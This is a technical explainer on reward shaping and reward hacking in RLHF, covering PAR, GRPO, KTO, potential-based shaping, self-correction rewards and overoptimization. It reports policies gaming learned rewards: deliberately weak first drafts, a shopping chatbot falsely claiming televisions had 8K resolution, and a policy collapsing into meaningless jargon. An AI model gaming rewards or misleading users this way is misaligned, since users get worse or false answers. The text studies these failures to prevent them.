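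The sigmoid preserves the order of any two individual answers but changes how much a higher score is worth. This matters whenever training trades off gains against risks or the KL penalty. Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on whether the joke that scored 6 was really that good.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation from a definition of success. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy that weights each answer's original probability by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The best policy for a reward u weights it by e^(u/β), so the two match when

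u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β at 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. The smaller factor seems better because a reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably.

The same transformation helps when developers add up rewards for different qualities. If one answer beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, their raw rewards have the same total. The sum of the transformed rewards corresponds to the probability of being good on both counts (if people judge the two independently), which is 1.8 times as high for the balanced answer.

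In the experiments, policies trained on transformed rewards beat the starting model more often than policies trained on raw rewards did, at every distance from that model. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two shortcuts that raw rewards encouraged. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the algebra, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

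Preference as Reward (PAR) drops the logarithm. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, define it as

R(x, y) = (1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m))

where y_1 to y_M are answers from the starting model. The reward is therefore the reward model's own estimate of how often the new answer would beat a reference, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

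| Score relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR, one reference) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| +6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both flatten out above the reference. Below it, the log-sigmoid keeps falling by about 1 for every point, while the sigmoid flattens again. PAR uses the sigmoid, so it gives a policy far below the reference almost no extra reward for improving. This rarely matters at the start of training, because a policy that begins as a copy of the starting model scores close to the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest.

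### What the PAR experiments found

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They compared PAR with unshaped rewards and seven other remedies. After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged its answers against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage longer answers often have. The last column gives the overall MT-Bench score out of 10.

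| Method | What it does | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped PPO | Uses the raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Reg | Penalises large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |
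| Meanstd | Standardises scores by their running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clip | Keeps scores within one deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Minmax | Rescales scores by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | Compares with the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | Averages sigmoids of the differences | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained without reward shaping had stopped answering questions. When asked for slides on microchips in aerospace, it produced grand technical phrases that meant almost nothing. During a second pass through the data, the win rates of WARM and Minmax also fell, but PAR's did not. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten.

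The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates what PAR adds to well-run training. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.005), and the table shows the policies at the end of the pass rather than at their best. In separate runs, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the unshaped policy's win rate, and so did capping the raw reward. PAR also strengthens the penalty indirectly, because its reward cannot exceed 1 and so weighs less against a KL penalty with the same β. Fu and colleagues say that PAR has limited effect on the best win rate a policy reaches, and that its main benefit is making it less important to stop training at exactly the right time.

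They attribute much of that benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the coming reward and whose predictions it uses as a baseline. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and poor predictions lead to erratic updates. Their proof is weak because it only caps the variance of the total reward at 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at the discount factor they used, γ = 0.999. The training curves are better evidence, since the critic's error was much steadier with PAR.

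If the critic is the problem, PAR should matter less under GRPO, which has no critic and already limits the size of each signal. In a group of five, for example, no advantage can exceed 2. Results from further tests on HH-RLHF with four base models mostly fit this prediction. Under PPO without reward shaping, the policy's win rate fell to zero for Gemma2-9B and collapsed for Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR kept both stable. Under GRPO, the two Gemma models stayed fairly stable with or without PAR, and Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher without it, at about 84% against 81%.

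Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. Under GRPO, which has no critic, its win rate without shaping fell from about 68% to 52% while its score kept rising. PAR reduced the drop, and the win rate ended near 62%. Under A2C, which has a critic, the same model was stable without shaping. Reward hacking can therefore happen without a critic, so an unstable critic is a better explanation for the sudden collapses than for reward hacking. DPO reached a win rate of about 74% on this model.

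### Rewards that depend on the group

The argument for the group average assumes that an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in its group. Some newer rewards do, such as a bonus for answers that differ from one another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group average from such rewards changes the objective.

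Suppose the reward is q(1 + 2d), where q is an answer's quality and d is its distance from the other answer in a group of two. Two good but completely different answers, with q = 0.8 and d = 1, each get 2.4. Two identical answers of the same quality have d = 0, so each gets 0.8. In both cases each answer's reward equals the group average, so both advantages are 0 and the policy gets no training signal from the distance bonus.

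In general, with K answers per group, the expected update favours answers according to

own(y) + α · ext(y)

Here own(y) is the answer's expected reward, and ext(y) is the total expected reward of the other answers in its group. Raising the group's average reward requires α, the weight on ext(y), to be 1. Without a baseline α is 0, and with GRPO it is −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size. GRPO therefore raises an answer's score for lowering the others' rewards. Under GRPO, a simple pairwise diversity bonus keeps none of its proper weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

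Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the group:

A_k = R(all K answers) − (K/(K − 1)) · R(the answers without k)

R is the total reward of a set, calculated as if that set were the whole group. Groups of two need a separately estimated baseline, because a single answer has no other answer to differ from. The test used survey questions, where the policy was supposed to match the distribution of people's answers. The squared error was 0.20 before training. With two samples per question, GRPO raised it to 0.49 by giving the majority answer almost every time, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

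A common group-dependent reward is the win rate, the share of the other answers in the group that an answer beats. Win rates in a group always average one half, so no policy can raise the average, and training rewards an answer only for beating the policy's other answers. A developer may want this, but if preferences form a cycle, there may be no best policy for training to settle on.

Some evidence suggests that win rates reduce gaming. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, found that training directly on a reward model's scores made the pictures drift towards a dark style. Converting the same model's scores into win rates within each group made the drift much weaker. The reward model had not changed, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that, with win rates, an image with an extremely high score earns no more than one that narrowly beats the rest.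 But a narrow win still counts as a full win, so win rates don't solve the problem of noise between nearly equal answers.

That experiment scored every image separately before comparing the scores. A judge that reads two answers together would bring back the bias toward confident or wordy answers that Tripathi and colleagues found. It would also take more computation, because a group of eight answers needs only eight separate scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), another study of images, trains its reward model on pairs but scores images one at a time during policy training, partly for this reason.

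### The reference point in Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) draws on prospect theory to build a reference point into the loss, and it needs no separate reward model. It learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, so it can use a thumbs-up without a second answer for comparison (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024).

The implied reward of an answer is how much more likely the policy has become to write it, r = log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. Training maximises

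σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

Here β controls how quickly the value flattens out. If β is 0.1, a good answer has r = 10, and z₀ is 4, the value is σ(0.6), or about 0.65. If an update raises r to 15 but also raises z₀ to 9, the value is still 0.65. To make progress, training has to make good answers more likely without moving the policy away from the starting model in general.

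Calculating z₀ properly would mean sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log ratios and replace the average with 0 if it is negative. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but it seems to help. Removing z₀ lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on a set of mixed reasoning tasks.

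Loss aversion was less useful. The loss can weight good and bad answers differently, but the default weights them equally, and halving the weight on good answers cut the reasoning score to 30.5%. The team generally recommends giving good answers equal or slightly greater total weight, except where avoiding bad outcomes matters most, as with toxic language. KTO therefore uses Kahneman and Tversky's reference point and flattening curve but usually leaves out loss aversion.

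Because of this flattening, examples with r far from z₀ in either direction hardly affect training. If the policy gives a supposedly good answer a very low probability, the label may be wrong, and ignoring the example is sensible. But the answer may also be good in a way the policy hasn't learned yet, in which case KTO ignores an example the policy should be trained on. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) applies the same kind of reference point to robot control, where people label stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe.

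### When the reference point is in the wrong place

A flattening curve protects against inflated scores only if the reference is at a sensible level. Suppose the reference answer is so bad that a mediocre answer scores 5 above it and an excellent one scores 8 above it. The sigmoid converts these margins into rewards of 0.993 and almost 1.000. With β at 0.1, the best policy favours the excellent answer by a factor of only 1.07, so training provides little incentive to produce it.

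When the starting model writes the references, they are worst on the prompts it handles worst, so the reward may flatten out first where the policy has most left to learn.

A reference that is too good causes a different problem. If those two answers score 8 and 5 points below the reference, the sigmoid gives both almost nothing. The log-sigmoid still separates them by about 3 points, the same as the raw scores, so it doesn't protect against inflated scores. Wang and colleagues therefore aimed for a reference score that is good but within reach. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used the score of a plain refusal such as "I can't answer that".

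Even with a well-placed reference, improvement is harder to see once the reward flattens. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when the reward curve levels off, but it would also level off if the policy were still improving beyond the range the reward can register. In their tests, the flattening probably hid little useful information. The reward model picked the right answer in only about 70% of pairs, and its estimates became a poor guide to DeepSeek-V3's verdicts once it gave an answer more than about an 80% chance of beating the reference. A more accurate reward model might be reliable at higher estimates, and flattening the reward in the same way would then discard useful information. How fast the reward should flatten is still an open question.

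Moving the reference up with the policy would keep the reward from flattening, but it would also remove the protection against exploits. With a fixed reference, going from 5 to 6 points above it raises the sigmoid by 0.004. If the reference has moved up to the policy's current level, a one-point gain raises the sigmoid by 0.23, about 55 times as much. That helps if the extra point reflects real quality, but if it comes from an exploit, training would reward it as strongly as it would have at the start. Clip may have failed for this reason, since its ceiling rises with the running mean of the scores.

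The group average in GRPO also shifts as the policy changes. This does not change the objective unless there is a nonlinear transformation, but the advantages add up to zero whether the answers are getting better or worse. To tell whether the answers are improving, a developer has to track something else, ideally a measure that the policy isn't training on.

### Showing the judge a reference answer

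All of these methods represent the reference as a number. A developer can also show a written reference answer to a language model acting as a judge, which gives the judge information it may lack, such as the correct date or the steps of a calculation.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reference answer helps a model choose the better of two answers. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. Across five datasets with human verdicts, the average accuracy of 11 open models rose from 73.7% to 79.1% when the prompt included a reference and told them to check facts against it and consider how closely each answer matched it. The instructions mattered a great deal. Two earlier prompts that included a reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

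Weak judges improved the most. Mistral 7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and one Qwen model became slightly worse. A reference from a stronger model adds little when the judge can already answer correctly without it.

The team then used such judges in training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3, then had it write five new answers to each of 60,000 prompts and judge them using DeepSeek-V3's answers as references. They then trained it with DPO on the best and worst answers to each prompt. The resulting policy scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 67.5 when the judge had no references and 73.9 when a trained reward model chose the pairs. Rewarding overlap in wording with the reference gave a score of only 56.4, so the judge did more than check for shared phrases. Other language models graded all these results, so it is unclear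 how people would have rated them.

There is less evidence on gaming. On a dataset of answers designed to look better than they are, references raised the judges' accuracy from 67.8% to 74.9%, which suggests that a reference makes a judge less likely to be misled by polish. But nobody had optimised those answers against these particular judges. In the training experiment, the policy wrote all its answers before DPO began, so it could not find a trick that worked on the judge and repeat it.

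A policy trained for longer could learn to copy the references' style. Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked only which answer was more similar to the reference. It was nearly as accurate, at 77.7%, but would reward such copying directly. Their better prompt tells the judge to discourage content that the reference doesn't contain, so an answer about a medicine could lose marks for a useful warning that GPT-4o had left out of the reference.

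## Rewarding improvement over earlier results

When the baseline is a policy's own earlier result, the policy can influence it. For example, if a developer rewards a second draft for being better than the first, the policy can make a large improvement easy by writing a bad first draft.

### When a poor first attempt pays

Suppose a policy answers a question twice, and a reward model scores each attempt from 0 to 10. The developer wants a good final answer and also wants to encourage revision, so the reward is the second score plus the gain over the first:

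R = r₂ + (r₂ − r₁) = 2r₂ − r₁

If the reward is the second score plus the improvement over the first, scores of 7 then 8 earn 8 + 1 = 9, while scores of 2 then 8 earn 8 + 6 = 14. The user ends up with an equally good answer, but the policy earns 5 more for writing a bad one first. A bad first draft may also make the second worse, which limits the exploit, but lowering the first score still raises the reward whenever the second score falls by less than half as much.

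The remedy is to treat the first attempt as a change too, measured from a fixed level. If that level is 0, the first attempt earns r₁ and the total becomes

r₁ + r₂ + (r₂ − r₁) = 2r₂

Both pairs of scores now earn 16. A policy that starts at 2 instead of 7 loses 5 on the first attempt, and its larger gain afterwards only makes up for that loss.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement-learning researchers call extra rewards of this kind shaping. They use them when the real reward comes so late or so rarely that a policy would seldom find it by trial and error. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to a goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

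F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Each state in between appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the policy arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only the first and last states remain.

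The shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if those ends do not depend on what the policy does, so the policy must not control the starting state. In a task that ends, every final state must have the same potential, usually 0. In a task that continues forever, a γ below 1 shrinks the final term to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. The shaping must also use the same γ as the rest of training, and a state's potential must be the same when the policy leaves it as when the policy arrived.

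The bonus in the two-attempt example fails because it starts counting after the first attempt, so the policy chooses its own starting potential. A correct version sets the potential to 0 before the first attempt, to r₁ after it and to 0 at the end. The policy earns r₁, then r₂ − r₁, for a total of r₂. (Leaving the final potential at r₂ gives the 2r₂ from before, which is harmless only because it doubles something the developer already wanted.)

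*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any addition not based on a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environment. The exceptions are rescaling the whole reward and cases where the developer knows more about the environment. The guarantee holds even when a learned potential is wrong. If the potential is too high for some intermediate state, a policy that goes there gains the excess on arrival and loses it on leaving. A bad potential can therefore waste training time, but it doesn't change the goal, and it doesn't fix a faulty underlying reward either.

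*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known example of rewarding progress without penalising lost progress. An agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In one version, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. If each lap took it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back, with one point per metre gained, it would earn 10 points a lap without ending up any closer to the goal. Subtracting a point for each metre lost would make every lap worth 0.

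### What loss aversion changes

People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so a reward modelled on their judgments might too. If we weight losses by Kahneman and Tversky's factor of 2.25 and ignore the curvature of their value function for now, each lap would earn 10 − 22.5 = −12.5. Loss aversion would therefore penalize riding in circles, not just remove the incentive for it.

Loss aversion does not discourage a low first score when that score carries no penalty of its own. Scores of 2 then 8 contain no loss, so they still earn 14. Loss aversion can even strengthen the incentive to start low. Suppose the second attempt is equally likely to score 6 or 8. After a first score of 7, the average reward is 7 without loss aversion and 6.4 with it, because the second score may be lower than the first. After a first score of 2, the average is 12 either way, because both possible second scores are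 improvements.

Loss aversion also penalises useful detours. A rider who must go 10 metres away from the goal to reach a bridge, and then regains those 10 metres, receives a net penalty of 12.5 for a route that ordinary shaping would treat as neutral. A writer who takes a draft apart before improving it would be penalised in the same way. Adding back the curvature creates another problem, because many small gains are then worth more than one large gain of the same total. A policy that climbed 1,000 points one at a time and then fell all the way back at once would gain 1,000 and lose about 982. Under the full value function, a policy can therefore earn net reward by looping if it climbs slowly enough and falls suddenly.

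### Teaching language models to correct themselves

The two-attempt problem arises in practice when developers train language models to revise their answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe, in which the policy answers a question, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. A program scores the first attempt (r₁) and the second (r₂), giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. When the team rewarded correctness alone, the policy learned to give its best answer first and then hardly change it, so they added a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt's reward, with α = 10.

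| First attempt, second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Training a policy on the total would strongly encourage it to get the first answer wrong. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first attempt earns nothing. The first score is fixed by the time the policy writes the second attempt, so subtracting 10r₁ works like an ordinary baseline. On average, the bonus then only gives the second attempt 11 times the weight. The drawback is that the first attempt earns no credit for being easy to check or repair.

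As another safeguard, the team begins with a stage that rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the starting model's. The policy therefore learns to revise before later training changes its first attempts.

On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash originally got 52.6% right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. After training, it got 60.0% and 64.4%. Revision improved mainly because the policy changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Training without the bonus gave 60.0% and 62.6%, so the bonus accounts for nine problems out of 500, a difference that could easily be chance. On the coding test HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference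 of two problems, so neither test shows the policy making its first answers worse to earn the bonus.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tested the incentive directly. They trained models of about a billion parameters to write code twice, scored each attempt by the fraction of unit tests it passed, and used the reward

R = (r₂ − r₁) + w · r₁

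Unlike SCoRe, their method assigns the whole reward to each attempt. With w = 0, training often drove the first score down, as expected from the formula. With w = 1, only the second score counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. The team settled on w = 0.5, which makes the reward r₂ − 0.5r₁, half the reward in the two-attempt example.

The incentive to start badly therefore remains, but first attempts did not collapse. Before any training, and with three worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 43.8% of a set of basic Python problems right at the first attempt and 44.6% at the second. After training, it got 45.0% and 54.2%. A likely reason is that small models mostly copy their first answer. Among the untrained model's wrong second answers, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the second answer copies the first, a point lost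 on the first attempt is also lost on the second, and the policy ends up worse off. A model better at rewriting from scratch would not have this protection.

Cho and colleagues could not simply adopt SCoRe's preliminary stage, because holding the first attempt fixed made training collapse. They attribute this to the copying too, since a penalty that keeps the first answer fixed also restricts a nearly identical second one. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a system that writes code to reproduce charts, starts with several second attempts that share one first attempt. All have the same first score, so none can gain from a worse first attempt. A later stage trains both attempts together, so any bonus for improvement needs safeguards again.

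Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they saw policies exploit the reward in their own code by degrading the first answer. In their method, a model answers a question, writes the strongest case against its answer, rules on that case and then gives a final answer. A correct first answer earns 1. A correct final answer also earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. A model that is right throughout therefore earns 2, as does one that starts wrong and finds the right answer unaided. One that takes the right answer from the objection earns 1. Judging the objection correctly adds 0.4 in every case, so a wrong first answer never earns more than a right one that leads to the same ending.

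First answers improved with this reward. Their average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Other forms of training also raised accuracy, so Abbasloo and Cheng treat the gain only as a check that the models did not learn the exploit. They also trained both models with SCoRe. Gemma's first answers then averaged 32.9%, compared with about 37% for the other methods, and varied far more between runs. The bonus might have limited their improvement, but half of SCoRe's training deliberately keeps first answers as they were, which may be enough to explain the lower average.

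Their reward also subtracts 0.5 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.5 for refusing a valid objection. Although these penalties are equal, training made the Qwen model more stubborn. In a test where every model received the same first answers and objections, it kept 89.4% of the correct answers, up from 53.4%, but accepted only 58.3% of the valid objections, down from 84.0%. Raising the penalty for refusing a valid objection from 0.5 to 2 changed these figures to 84.1% and 64.8%. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a developer who checked only whether first answers stayed accurate would have missed the stubbornness.

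### Paying for progress in reasoning and long tasks

A developer can measure progress at many points in a long solution. Suppose a model estimates that a half-finished proof has a 30% chance of leading to the right answer, and the next step raises this to 50%. A shaping reward adds 0.2 for that step and subtracts 0.2 if a later step undoes the gain. If the developer rewarded only rises, a policy could collect reward repeatedly by questioning a sound step and then reaffirming it, like the bicycle riding in circles.

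*SHAPE* (2026) rewards reasoning steps for gains in this kind of potential, with a discount that depends on the step's length, so longer steps earn less. The original theorem requires the same discount everywhere, but *SHAPE* intentionally departs from it to encourage shorter reasoning as well as correct answers.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's rating of the reasoning as the potential and sets it to 0 for the bare question. The intermediate ratings then cancel in the sum, leaving only the rating of the finished response. This saves computation, because the steps in between don't have to be rated, and it removes the incentive to manipulate their ratings. But a policy can still gain by writing a finished response whose reasoning the model overrates, unless something else in the reward offsets the final rating.

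Rewarding improvement also requires a definition of progress. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model splits a task into subtasks and writes a function that measures progress on each. Training uses changes in overall progress as a shaping reward. If the language model misjudges a subtask, the policy may explore in the wrong direction for a while, but under the conditions above it gains nothing from staying there.

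*Tev* (2026), which builds long tasks for software agents, gives up the guarantee so that a failed run that nearly succeeded scores higher than one that achieved nothing. Otherwise, an agent that always fails would learn nothing. It keeps the weaker guarantee that every run passing the final check scores higher than every run failing it.

This protects the ranking of individual runs but not of policies. Suppose a cautious policy always fails with a progress score of 0.8, while a bolder one passes half the time with a score of 1 and otherwise fails with 0.4. The cautious policy averages 0.8 and the bold one 0.7, so training would favour the policy that never finishes the task. A developer can reduce this risk by capping the reward for failed runs. With a cap of 0.4, the bold policy would score much higher than the cautious one, but near misses would stand out less from other failures. The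 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term may give the policy something else to exploit.

### Rewards that need a memory

All of this shaping adds to a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation. Some goals can't be expressed this way. A robot that earns a point whenever it delivers coffee can take the cup back and deliver it again. For the robot to earn the point only once, the reward has to depend on whether it has already delivered the coffee.

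*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) represents such rewards as a machine with a limited number of memory states. Each observation moves the machine to another memory state and produces a reward. The robot needs only two states, "not yet delivered", in which a delivery earns a point, and "delivered", in which it earns nothing. The algorithm learns the machine by running experiments in the environment. The telescoping argument applies again once the potential depends on both the situation and the memory state.

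Human raters have memories too. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) assumes that a rater watches a sequence of actions in order while a hidden state h builds up:

h_t = δ(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_t), with reward R(s_t, a_t, h_t)

Training has to estimate the update rule δ and the initial state h₀ as well as R, but the model can then represent a preference about order, such as wanting a warning before the instructions it applies to. The hidden state can also represent the rater's mood, or a bias in how the rater combines impressions into an overall verdict. Labels alone may not show which of these the model has learned. If raters like a decent step more after a dreadful one, a model that predicts their ratings accurately will reproduce that, and a policy can earn reward by taking a dreadful step first. This is the two-attempt exploit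 again, except that the model has learned the subtraction, so no minus sign appears in the reward formula.

Conversations are the most common case where a reward model needs history. In ordinary training, the earlier turns come from a dataset, but in multi-turn training the policy continues its own conversation with a simulated user, so the reward model sees the policy's previous replies. That could help it catch tricks that look harmless once but become tiresome when repeated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports, for example, that its policy's replies often began with "Okay".

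They tested whether giving the reward model the conversation history was enough, scoring each reply in light of the conversation so far and averaging the scores. It was not, because the policy still gamed the reward model with some of the habits it had developed in single-turn training, including piling up questions and offering users a menu of options. Averaging does penalise a bad opening, since the opening's own low score brings down the average. But a reward model that is given the history does not necessarily penalise repetition, particularly if its training conversations rarely contained it.

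### Judging after the consequences

History can also include what happened after the answer. Someone who rates shopping advice as the chat ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators the consequences before they give feedback. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them.

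The main experiment involved a shop with three options per product. The chatbot could see all the features, but the simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one option or none. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying something unsuitable had a utility of −1. A suitable purchase had a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest 8K model costs $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

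Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task, using Llama 3.1 70B to simulate the customer, the evaluator and the outside world. They then trained smaller Llama models on either immediate or hindsight feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, eventually below 0, which meant customers would have been better off buying nothing. One trained chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that no option had 8K. The team also reports gains in both measures in an online study with people.

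The simulated consequences don't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work, as long as the chatbot's claims can't change them. The developer can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Telling the customer that a television has 8K then doesn't give it 8K in the simulation. This argument applies only to the predicted outcome. The evaluator still remembers the conversation, and the chatbot still influences what the customer buys.

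An evaluator with hindsight also misses whatever the simulation omits. A customer may learn that the television works without learning that a cheaper one would have been just as good. Liang and colleagues tested both limited and full information, and found that satisfaction matched utility more closely with full information. A single simulated outcome can also make a reckless recommendation look wise by luck, as with the van that survived the tunnel. Showing the evaluator several possible outcomes would help.

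Satisfaction may also depend on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot helps to set. A chatbot that described a good television as mediocre could earn a higher rating when the television turned out well, much as a score of 2 makes a later 8 look impressive. Underpromising did not prevent utility from rising in these experiments, but it could discourage customers from making a good purchase. Asking evaluators whether the purchase met the customer's stated needs, rather than how pleased the customer was, would reduce the chatbot's incentive to lower expectations.

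## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward

A developer can find the flaw in a formula such as 2r₂ − r₁ by doing the arithmetic, but the errors in a learned reward are harder to find because they aren't written out anywhere. They do more damage the harder a policy is trained on the scores.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The answers differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The winner is usually a good answer that the reward model also overrates. On average, its score is 3.55 above the mean, half from quality and half from error. Its quality is therefore 1.77 above the mean, compared with 2.51 if the reward model made no errors.

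Random errors like these waste some of the selection but don't reverse it. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score s (both measured from their averages) is

E[quality | s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A higher score predicts a better answer, however strongly the developer selects for high scores. Quality can fall, though, if the reward model's largest errors tend to be on poor answers. Suppose the model scores nearly every answer perfectly, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score above that of any answer without the trick. The answers with the trick are only of average quality.

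| Answers per prompt | Chance that a trick answer wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

A developer who stopped testing at 100 answers would have seen only improvement.

Reinforcement learning also selects high-scoring answers, but in many small steps. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the harmful errors are those that change the sign of an answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group average. Suppose a group of three answers has true qualities of 3, 2 and 1, but the reward model gives the worst one a score of 4. The group average is then 3, so the update makes the worst answer more likely and the second-best less likely. The next update starts from a policy that already writes the worst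 answer more often.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and falls as optimisation continues. Using human judgements would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

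They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, so the policy itself never changes. The other method was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. To measure how far each method had gone, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0.8 for four answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

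Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the losses build up. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n gains 1.6 at a distance of 2. The gain peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5, falls back to 1.6 at 8 and is gone at 10. Meanwhile the proxy's score, which is all a developer normally sees, keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. (These coefficients are only for illustration. Reaching a distance of 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.)

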